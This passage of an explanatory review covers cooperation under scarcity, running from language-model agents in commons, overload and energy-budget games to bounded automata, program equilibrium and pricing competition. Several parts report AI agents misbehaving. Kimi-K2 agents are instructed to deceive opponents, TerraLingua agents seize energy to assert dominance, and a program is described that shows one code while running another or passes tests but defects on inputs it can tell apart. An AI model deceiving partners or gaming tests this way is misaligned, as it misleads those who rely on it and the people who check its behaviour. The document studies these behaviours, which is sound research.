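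Nearly all of this evidence comes from games with two agents. Foerster and colleagues' formula extends to more than two agents, but they tested it only on pairs. Morri and colleagues used only two because an agent with a single opponent can trace a defection to that opponent and punish it.

Shaping a group's behavior may require several agents to do it at once. In the four-agent public goods game with a tripled pot, an agent that contributes a unit loses a quarter of a unit after its share of the pot is returned. Suppose one other agent reciprocates by contributing in proportion to how many of the remaining three do. One more contributor raises the reciprocator's contribution by at most a third of a unit, which returns a quarter of a unit to that contributor, so it only breaks even. If all three of the others reciprocate, the contributor gains half a unit.

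*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as a method that works with more than two agents. The method favours actions that help another agent if the learning agent's recent actions have turned out well for it, and actions that hurt the other agent if they have turned out badly. It adds a term to the learning rule for each other agent and needs an estimate of how much each of them gains. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the method's published result in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in any of six attempts.

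A partner that learns from thousands of other agents at once would also be hard to shape, since each supplies only a small part of its experience.

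## Language-model agents in scarce and abundant settings

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent can act sensibly from the first round, because its model was trained on a great deal of human text, including accounts of overfishing and traffic congestion. However, it may share when taking more would benefit it, or take so much that it harms itself. Researchers have tested for these behaviors by varying the supply of goods, the agents' instructions, or both.

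### A shared reserve with different rates of regrowth

An early test was GovSim, a 2024 environment in which groups of language-model agents harvest a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) then examined how scarce a resource must be before depletion begins.

In one experiment, four copies of the same model each manage a site that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Each agent can store its surplus in a private battery or add it to a shared reserve. At night it can cut some of its demand, use its battery and request energy from the reserve. An agent that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short, so the four together are 11 kWh short per round. The grid supplies whatever the reserve cannot, but the agents are instructed to avoid using it.

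The reserve regrows like a fish stock. When it holds S kWh and its capacity is K = 60 kWh, it gains rS(1 − S/K) kWh per round. This gain peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the growth rate r. They instructed each agent to maintain its own electricity service and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but did not ask it to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals, and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

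The table shows how far the reserve fell below its half-full level, averaged over each run and then over ten runs per model.

| Peak regrowth per round | Total need per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

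At the lowest growth rate, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. In a further test, the reserve regrew quickly but the agents needed more, and they depleted it too. Depletion depended on the agents' need relative to regrowth. The study had 180 runs, including those in this test and in another with more reasoning.

The lack of any shortfall in the top row is not evidence of cooperation, because the reserve settles at about 43 kWh even if every agent requests all of the 2.75 kWh it lacks. At the lowest growth rate, the same behaviour would empty the reserve in round 10, even without the wear that heavy use causes. The models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average, so they probably held back or contributed a little. They needed to save only 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh per round between them, or 0.46 kWh each, which is less than 5 per cent of what an agent uses in a night.

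Selfishness alone does not explain why the models failed to preserve the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what agents would do if each chose a fixed policy for its own benefit. When these agents valued each round's service 95% as much as the previous round's, they preserved the reserve at every growth rate. At 90%, they depleted it about as badly as Grok did, although a planner acting for the whole group would still have preserved it. As in the repeated cap game, whether restraint benefits an agent depends on how much it values the future. The models behaved like impatient agents, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could have produced the same pattern.

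At the lowest growth rate, higher reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent but did not reduce GPT's or Grok's.

### The same stock per head in larger groups

Querying a model for every move becomes expensive when hundreds of agents take part. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either a collective or a selfish strategy, producing 9,216 programs for three games of 20 rounds each. Each program receives the number of agents that cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

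In the common-pool game, a cooperator takes half of its equal share of the stock and a defector takes all of it. If everyone cooperates, half the stock remains and it grows back to full, but if everyone defects when the stock is full, nothing remains to regrow. The stock starts at four units per agent for any group size, so this experiment varies the number of agents but not the supply per agent.

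A defector suffers less of the damage it causes when the group is larger. A lone defector in a group of four collects 4 units instead of 2, and the next round starts with 84 per cent of the full stock. In a group of 64 it gains the same 2 extra units, but the next round starts with 99 per cent. Contributors to the public goods game similarly get less back in larger groups. The game doubles the pot, so a contributed unit returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four and only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64.

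Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and instruction of higher-scoring users. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 rounds of copying per run. In the table, welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent). In the collective-risk game, the agents avert a disaster if at least half of them contribute.

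| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups helped partly because some of them, by chance, consisted entirely of agents with collective instructions, and these groups did very well. Melbinger and colleagues' bacteria-like populations benefited from small founding groups for the same reason.

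Without imitation, groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's collective strategies achieved high welfare in the common-pool game at every size tested, up to 256 agents. Gemini's collective strategies reached only about 50 per cent welfare in groups of 64. The collapse under imitation therefore came mainly from users switching to selfish instructions, which earned more in large groups.

### Plentiful food and more aggression

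Aggression rose with the supply of resources in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which 20 agents, all using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, start on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one per step and regains energy by stepping onto food. It can give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, produce offspring, send messages and leave notes for others. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. A run ends when all the agents have died or after 3,000 steps.

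The instructions for the main conditions give agents no goal but mention exploring, cooperating, competing and fighting as options. Each agent also receives random personality traits, including a level of dominance from submissive to controlling.

The study had eight conditions with five runs each. In the core condition, food was scarce and concentrated in a few places. In the abundant condition, it was plentiful and spread evenly. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the logs of each community of frequently interacting agents and labelled their behaviour. The abundant condition had the most aggression labels, at 0.33 per community after adjusting for community size, and the most displays of dominance. Its populations lasted 418.6 steps on average, compared with 1,671.4 in the core condition.

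Besides having more food, agents in the abundant condition saw their last 20 steps, while those in the core condition saw only the last one. A third condition combined scarce food with the 20-step memory, and its populations lasted 755.2 steps.

| Condition | Food | Steps of history | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce, clustered | 1 | 1,671.4 steps |
| Long memory | Scarce, clustered | 20 | 755.2 steps |
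| Abundant | Plentiful, even | 20 | 418.6 steps |

Almost three quarters of the drop in duration appeared when memory changed and food did not. The remaining 337 steps may be due to food or, with five runs per condition, to chance. Memory is less likely to explain the aggression, since communities in the long-memory condition had fewer aggression labels than those in the abundant condition.

*TerraLingua* attributes the aggression to reduced survival pressure, which left agents free to defend territory. Other results from the study complicate this explanation. When the language model labelled agents one at a time, the highest aggression score, 0.12, came from a condition where food was scarce and agents could not read one another's notes. The abundant condition scored 0.093. Agents in the two long-memory conditions also gave energy away more often than the rest, so the abundant condition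 had both more generosity and more aggression than the core one. Agents in the abundant condition interacted often, and about a third of their interactions were with agents from other communities, a much larger share than in the core condition. This may have given them more opportunities for both generosity and aggression.

The labels are uncertain. The labelling model checked its tags against the logs in a second pass, but it could still have mislabelled a boastful message as sustained hostility. Such errors would bias the comparison if agents wrote more boastful messages in one condition than in another. One agent in the abundant condition took 20 units from a neighbour and announced that it was "continuing to assert dominance in the area". Extra food would not satisfy a goal of dominance, which depends on an agent's standing relative to others.

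### Too many requests for one service

Seven medical devices that share a wireless channel can overload it even if none is designed to harm the others. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies this problem with N = 7 agents and a service that can handle C requests per round. If no more than C agents request access, each agent that made a request scores 1 and each of the others scores −1. If more than C agents request access, the service is overloaded and the scores are reversed.

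This is a coordination problem. When exactly C agents request access, no agent gains by switching, because a requester that held back would fall from 1 to −1, and an agent that joined them would cause an overload and still score −1. The agents only need to settle which of them go ahead, but they cannot discuss it.

Johnson used versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device. Each model sees how many agents requested access in recent rounds and predicts the next number. From this prediction, a separate program computes the probability f that demand will stay within C. The agent then requests access with probability

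pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five populations of agents. In the simplest, agents request access at random with probability C/N, where C is the service's capacity and N is the number of agents. The others add learning, different models or both, and agents in the most sophisticated population also form groups with others of similar disposition. Johnson calculated the results for the two simplest populations and simulated the rest 20 times for 500 rounds at each capacity from 1 to 6. The more sophisticated populations generally overloaded the service more often than the simplest one when C/N was below about 0.5, and less often when it was higher. At C = 1, the population with groups overloaded the service in 91.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent for random requests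 with probability 1/7. At C = 5, random requests cause an overload in 36 per cent of rounds, while the most sophisticated populations almost never do.

The simplest population has an advantage unrelated to intelligence. Each of its agents requests access with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so on average exactly C agents request access. The language-model agents don't have either number. The separate program uses C to interpret their forecasts but does not adjust their average demand to match it.

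The point at which the results cross over also owes much to the design. In the two most sophisticated populations, Johnson spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so they average 1/2. If all seven agents make the same forecast f, their average request probability is

f/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1/2,

whatever the forecast. About 3.5 agents then request access whether the capacity is 1 or 6. That is too many for a capacity of 1 or 2 and fits comfortably within 5 or 6, although some capacity goes unused. Dispositions shift as the agents adapt, but Johnson reports that average demand in the population with groups stays around 3 to 4 even when capacity is higher. Johnson's own explanation is that agents split into two opposing groups of about three, plus one loner, and overloads become rare once each group fits within C. Both accounts put the crossover near half the population.

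The scoring can also favour an overload. At C = 2, the seven agents score 2 − 5 = −3 in total if two request access and 4 − 3 = 1 if three do. A mild overload also gives the group a better score at C = 1. An agent that learns to raise its score under scarcity may therefore not be learning to protect the service. In the population with groups at C = 1, agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds. The service worked in fewer than 9 per cent of rounds, so most of these wins must have come from holding back.

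Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger models in the same game and told every agent the number of agents (N) and the capacity (C). With four agents and a capacity of two, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused an overload in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller models from the same companies. If each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to request access, three or four would request it, causing an overload, in 5 of the 16 equally likely cases, or 31.25 per cent. Because the agents knew N and C, missing information cannot explain why they caused more overloads than coin tosses would. A likely reason is that models that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice, while coin tosses are independent.

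The effect of model size is less certain, because the 43 runs in the study also differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how the researchers added randomness to the agents' choices. Personality alone could make a large difference. In two groups that both used the larger models, with three agents and a capacity of one, the cautious group caused an overload in 25 per cent of rounds and the optimistic group in 89 per cent.

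### When thinking uses up energy

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates five agents for which computation is the scarce resource. Agents use energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate, including their reasoning. Each token uses 0.015 units times the square root of the model's size in billions of parameters, so 1,000 tokens use 30 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter one. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, which are worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some.

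The agents use three models of about 4 billion parameters (Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Qwen3.5-4B) and two larger ones, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of all five agents. They made rewards scarce by cutting the questions per round from 12 to 6. Each setting had five runs of up to 30 rounds. The donation figures below are the share of each agent's actions that were donations, averaged across agents.

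| | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Total energy, 12 jobs | Total energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds active, three small models | 30 | 30 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| Rounds active, Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Rounds active, Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Actions spent on donations | 0% | 0% | 11% | 12% |

Halving the number of jobs had mixed effects. Qwen3-8B ran out of energy sooner under both instructions, but the small models survived about as long as before. With the shared goal, two of them earned more per unit of energy used. Hansen and colleagues suggest that choosing a job from a shorter list took less energy. The cut made it harder to find a job that was both suitable and free, and agents chose the same job more often. But six jobs were still enough for five agents to have one each, so jobs weren't so scarce that an agent had to go without.

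The instruction had a much clearer effect on donations. Agents told to maximise their own energy made none at either level of supply. Agents given the shared goal donated mainly to the two larger models, and sometimes ran out of energy as a result. With 12 jobs, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so the donations probably lowered the total the agents were supposed to maximise.

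Reducing the energy used per token had a larger effect than reducing the number of jobs. When Hansen and colleagues stopped scaling this energy by model size, each token used half as much for the 4-billion-parameter models and a third as much for Qwen3.5-9B. No agent ran out of energy, and none donated under either instruction. Sharing also loses its purpose in Mazzolini and Celani's food-sharing game once everyone has enough. In a separate test, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone, but only Qwen3-8B did so, four times.

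### Why the results differ

The experiments used different games and counted different things as success, so their results are hard to add up.

| Study | Models | Runs | What varied | Cooperation or success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Three low-cost models, four copies at a time | 180 | Regrowth of the reserve | Keeping the reserve at least half full |
| Willis and colleagues | Three low-cost models that wrote programs | 100 per game and group size, with imitation | Group size, at a fixed stock per head | Contributing or harvesting less |
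| *TerraLingua* | One model with 32 billion parameters | 5 per condition | Food, its distribution and memory | Labels such as altruism and aggression |
| Johnson | Six models below 0.5 billion parameters | 20 per capacity | Capacity C | Avoiding overload |
| Mori and Johnson | Three smaller and three larger models | 43 | Model size, personality, N and C | Avoiding overload |
| Hansen and colleagues | Five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters | 5 per setting | Jobs, price of thinking and instructions | Donating energy |

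Scarcity caused the clearest damage in the energy commons, where supply fell below what the agents needed. In the Energy Society, jobs still outnumbered agents even when jobs were scarcer, and most of the small models coped. *TerraLingua* gave its agents no goal that a certain amount of food could satisfy, so "plentiful" there means more food per place, not necessarily enough for each agent's aims.

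Whether goodwill would help depends on the type of game. In the energy commons, every agent that saves a little leaves more for the others. In Johnson's game, an agent that holds back helps only if too many others are requesting access, and if all seven hold back, nobody uses the service. These agents need a way to take turns or a source of independent randomness. Danassis and colleagues' fishers solved a similar problem with a shared sequence of numbers, without any agent having to become more generous. Poor results in Johnson's game are therefore not evidence that intelligent agents are less willing to cooperate.

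In Gathering, reinforcement learners attacked more when apples were scarce, because removing a rival then earned them more apples. The agents in *TerraLingua* had no such training. Their aggression could come from the dominance trait in their prompts or from what their model had learned about how people behave, so it need not depend on how valuable the food is.

Only Hansen and colleagues tested two different goals at each level of supply. Changing the goal raised donations from zero to 11 or 12 per cent of actions, while halving the number of jobs changed the figure by about one percentage point. When thinking used fewer resources, donations stopped because no agent needed them. The agents' willingness to help came from their instructions, while scarcity determined whether any agent needed help. This experiment used small models, and none of the others used the most capable models of late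 2026. None of these experiments allowed agents to sign enforceable contracts, one of the remedies that the CoopEval benchmark tests.

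## How limits on memory and computation affect cooperation

Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made learners more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in another. Theoretical results are clearer in two cases. Agents that know which round is the last can sustain cooperation with a small memory when they would fail to with a larger one. Programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round may need a lot of computation to cooperate.

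### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose Bill and Rose both know they will play the cap game ten times. As the opening section explained, both defect in round 10, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and it works just as well for a thousand rounds. Over ten rounds, each player earns 10, half of what they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

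Threats of retaliation cannot sustain cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. If a pair of strategies ever leads to cooperation, there is a last round in which either player might cooperate. A player who might cooperate in that round could gain 1 by defecting instead, and the other could not retaliate, because both defect in every later round anyway.

The argument assumes that players can carry out any plan, however complicated. A complete plan for ten rounds specifies a move for each of the 1,023 sequences of moves that the partner might have made so far. Neyman writes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a hundred rounds, writing down the number of possible plans would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

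### Ten rounds with a small memory

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that players who strictly maximise their payoffs can cooperate in a game of known length if the complexity of their strategies is limited. The players are finite automata, machines that are always in exactly one of a fixed list of states. Each state specifies a move and, for each move the partner might make, the next state. The states are the machine's whole memory, so it behaves identically after any two histories that lead to the same state.

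Tit for Tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It starts in the cooperating state, and in each later round it uses the state that matches its partner's last move.

In the ten-round cap game, two Tit for Tat machines earn 20 each. Against Tit for Tat, a player who hands over a cap loses 1 now and gets a cap worth 2 in the next round, except in round 10, when there is no next round. So the only sequence of moves that earns more than 20 is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21.

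A machine needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Its partner cooperates in every round, so its input never changes, and it can keep track of the round only by moving to a new state each time. If it returned to an earlier cooperating state, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. With nine states or fewer, no machine can score more than 20 against Tit for Tat, so Tit for Tat is in equilibrium with itself. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, states that in a game of N rounds, this equilibrium exists if the machines must have at least 2 and fewer than N states.

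A machine with one state must either always cooperate or always defect. Always defecting is better against either strategy, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium between two such machines. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every larger size, so a small memory makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The upper limit assumes that machines cannot toss coins. Suppose a nine-state machine cooperates for eight rounds and then tosses a coin before each remaining round, switching permanently to defection the first time it lands heads. Against Tit for Tat, it earns 20 if it switches in round 9 or not at all, and 21 if it switches in round 10. Its average is 20.25, so tossing a coin lets it earn more than 20 without the extra state it would otherwise need.

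### Machines that can count

Machines with enough memory to count the rounds can still cooperate in longer games. Neyman's 1985 result covers machines whose size is between the *k*th root and the *k*th power of the number of rounds, for any whole number *k*. If the game is long enough, some equilibrium gives payoffs within 1/*k* of those from full cooperation.

The Illinois slides sketch a proof by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis in which remembering strings of moves uses up the memory that players would need to count rounds. Each player opens with a random string of moves. The players then even out any difference in score and cooperate for a long stretch, stopping at intervals to play back a combination of the two strings. If either makes a mistake, the other defects forever. There are about a million possible strings of 20 moves, and a machine must be able to remember any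 of them. To count 100 rounds as well, it would need a separate state for each combination of string and round, or about 100 million states.

A limit on the number of states no longer protects cooperation when that limit grows exponentially with the length of the game. In the ten-round game, a machine with 1,023 states can have one for every possible history, so it can carry out any plan. If both players have such machines, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome again.

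*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation of this kind would collapse in the presence of noise, because it depends on using up the machine's capacity with a complicated pattern. One garbled move when the pattern is played would look like a deviation and set off permanent defection. The equilibrium shows that bounded players can cooperate, but it would be a poor design for real software.

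Restricting the available strategies can have a similar effect in an evolving population. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to its restricted set of strategies. In Nachbar's simulations of the finitely repeated game, defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, though partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

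### Doubts about the partner and the last round

A player may not know how much memory its partner has. Suppose the partner plays Tit for Tat but, with probability u, has a tenth state and uses it to defect in round 10. A player that always cooperates expects a total of 20 − 2u. A nine-state machine can guarantee itself 20 by defecting from round 9, which is better whenever u is above 0. An eight-state machine can defect from round 8 for a total of 19, which is better only if u is above 1/2. A machine with two to seven states can do no better than Tit for Tat, even if its partner is certain to defect in round 10.

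Limiting one player's memory can be enough to allow cooperation. If one player has at most seven states and the other has no limit, they can cooperate for nine rounds before the unlimited player defects and finishes with 21 points to the other's 18. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a similar result for long games, in which only one of the two machines needs a polynomial or subexponential bound on its number of states.

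Uncertainty about a partner can also lead players with unlimited memory to cooperate. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows that uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behaviour can explain why people cooperate even when they know which round is last. Suppose the partner plays Tit for Tat with probability π and otherwise always defects. A player can defect in every round, or cooperate until the last round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first.

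| Ten-round total | Against Tit for Tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, defect in round 10 | 21 | 9 |
| Always defect | 12 | 10 |

If π is the probability of meeting Tit for Tat, starting with cooperation in a ten-round game is better when 9π > 1 − π, or π > 1/10. In a game of N rounds the threshold is 1/N, so over a hundred rounds a chance of about 1 per cent is enough.

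If the players don't know which round is the last, a machine gains nothing from being able to count to it. The condition for cooperation is then the threshold on δ for games of uncertain length, which does not depend on memory.

### When each state has a price

A fixed limit on memory can help cooperation by preventing machines from counting to the last round. But cooperation can suffer if each memory state a machine has reduces its player's payoff. As the opening section explained, two grim-trigger players then gain by deleting the punishment state they never use, which removes the threat that sustained their cooperation.

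Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed an infinitely repeated game in which machines play for the players. The players care first about their average payoff and, if that is equal, prefer the machine with fewer states. When each state carries only a small penalty, opening with a few rounds of defection can keep the punishment state in use. This does not work in Rubinstein's game because players may trim their machines during play, so they would delete that state as soon as those rounds were over.

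A threat remains in a machine only if the machine also uses the threat's states in normal play. In Rubinstein's game, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. The players end up either defecting forever or taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns earns them a combined 2 per round, compared with 4 if they both cooperated.

This result depends on which machines the players may use and how they weigh the penalty for memory. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) prove that if memory is penalised and players can randomise over machines, every outcome of the ordinary folk theorem is possible again, including full cooperation.

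### Programs that read each other's code

Players who meet for only one round can't punish each other later, but visible source code can take the place of punishment. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to spend. Each dollar that either fund spends on global warming gives both funds 2 units of value, and each dollar a fund spends on cleaning up its own town gives that fund 3. If both spend locally, each gets 30,000 units. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000. If only one spends locally, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. In units of 10,000, this is the cap game with 2 added to every payoff.

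Each fund could instead submit a program that reads the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit the program from the opening section that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In the cap game, they earn 2 each. A player that submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects.

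*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this program CliqueBot. The two programs' code must match byte for byte, so even a renamed variable or an extra space leads to mutual defection. The two funds would probably fail this test because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, each may have code specific to its own causes.

A program could instead run the other program to determine its move. But if both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain eventually ends in cooperation, which every earlier level copies.

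The chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 1 per cent. Raising ε saves computation but makes the program easier to exploit. In the cap game, a constant defector earns 1 + 2ε against it, which is 1.02 when ε is 1 per cent. Raising ε to 25 per cent shortens the average chain to four runs but increases the defector's payoff to 1.5. Cooperating remains the best reply as long as ε is below 1/2.

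### Cooperation by proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a program could look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to *k* symbols long and cooperates if one of them proves that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot.

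When DupocBot plays against its copy, it seems that neither program can cooperate until the other does. The following argument resolves this circularity. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose X has a proof that both searches can find.
2. Each program then has a proof that the other will cooperate, so its code makes it cooperate too, and X is true.
3. This reasoning uses only the programs' code, so it can itself become a formal proof that *if* X is provable, X is true.
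4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever a system can prove such a conditional statement, it can also prove X outright.
5. Both searches find the proof of X, and both programs cooperate.

Neither program runs the other, so there is no endless loop. The programs can also have different code, because the proof is about their behaviour.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program must stop searching at some point. Andrew Critch proved a version for bounded searches. It applies to two programs that each cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate. Both cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, but if it is too low, both searches fail and both programs defect. Searching up to a high limit can take a lot of computation, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

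A larger budget doesn't help every pair cooperate. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two play each other with equal budgets of any size, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two must make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects. In the cap game, DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns 0.

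### Language models as readers of code

For a long time, reading an opponent's code was too difficult to be useful in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 open tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models have made reading code much easier.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes on strategies that use chance.

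The researchers then had pairs of agents, all using the model Kimi-K2, write programs to play ten rounds against each other. After each match, each agent saw its opponent's program and could rewrite its own, for ten matches. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types earned most when paired with the non-deceptive type, which lost a moderate amount to the other two.

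Programs that examined the opponent's code while playing were most common in the first match. Later programs relied on the history of moves, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often variants of Tit for Tat. Agents had moved much of their analysis of each other's programs to the time between matches, and only about 10 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

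These agents knew that each match lasted ten rounds, and a Python program can easily keep count. With the payoffs used, defecting only in the last round against Tit for Tat earns 32 instead of 30. A lack of memory therefore can't explain why the programs reciprocated. The models may have learned to reciprocate from the large literature on this game, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. They also simulated which type of agent would spread in a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population was stable if its agents were all deceptive or all non-deceptive, while in the Coin Game the plain payoff maximisers took over.

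Glass used nine strategies, each a short document written in plain language instead of code. A language model read two of them at a time and decided whether the first would split 60 units equally with the second or take everything. Each strategy in a pair played both roles. Under Glass's logarithmic utility, two sharers get 6.87 each, two takers get 4.11 each, and a taker facing a sharer gets 7.55 while the sharer gets 3.43. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which taking from a sharer yields only 0.68 more than sharing with one.

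A strategy that shares only with those that would share with it had the highest total, 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. The results hardly depended on which model did the reading, since two other models agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on at least 96 per cent of the 81 decisions.

However, the winning rule doesn't determine what happens when two such strategies meet, because "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent with it. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for DupocBot, but here the model chose sharing based on its own reading of the documents. A population in which everyone always takes is also still an equilibrium.

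### Code that differs from what the partner sees

All these results require players to run the code they show. If a player can display CliqueBot while running a program that defects, it gets 3 instead of 2, and its partner has no reason to trust the display. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, visible code adds no new equilibrium outcomes in which each player submits a single program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection.

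A program tested by someone who can't see its code may behave well on the test questions and defect on any input it can tell apart from them. Partial information can still be useful if it reveals something about behaviour. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that selection produced.

### Whose limit matters

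In a game with a known last round, going from one state to two helps cooperation because it lets machines reciprocate, but more memory reduces cooperation once it lets them time their defection. Most of the cooperation can survive even if only one player has a small memory.

Cooperation by proof requires both programs to have enough computation to find the proof. If one of two DupocBots stops searching too early, it defects. The other then defects too, however large its own budget, because it cannot prove the false claim that its partner will cooperate. Even when both have enough computation, the search is worthwhile only if it uses up less than cooperation gains. In the one-round cap game, that gain is 1 per player. An agent that uses up energy with every token, like those in the Energy Society, would do better to skip the proof and defect if finding it would use up more than that.

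## Price wars and collusion between pricing agents

Suppose two sellers offer the same computer file. Copying it costs almost nothing, so neither can run out. Customers are still scarce, because each buyer needs only one copy. The sellers cooperate by keeping the price high and defect by undercutting each other. Buyers are better off when the sellers defect, because they pay less.

### Unlimited copies and limited machines

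In Bertrand competition, two sellers offer the same product, each copy costs c to supply, and every buyer chooses the cheaper seller, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge the same price above c, they make a total profit of Π, or Π/2 each. A seller that charges a cent less takes every customer and makes almost Π, so no shared price above c is an equilibrium. At c, a seller that raises its price loses its customers and one that lowers it makes a loss, so neither gains by changing its price. For a file, c is close to zero, so buyers get it almost free and neither seller recovers the cost of producing the original.

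The undercutting argument assumes that the seller with the lower price can serve every buyer. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) models two sellers who produce first and then set prices. Under mild assumptions about demand, the outcome is the same as in Cournot competition, where sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts until buyers take everything produced.

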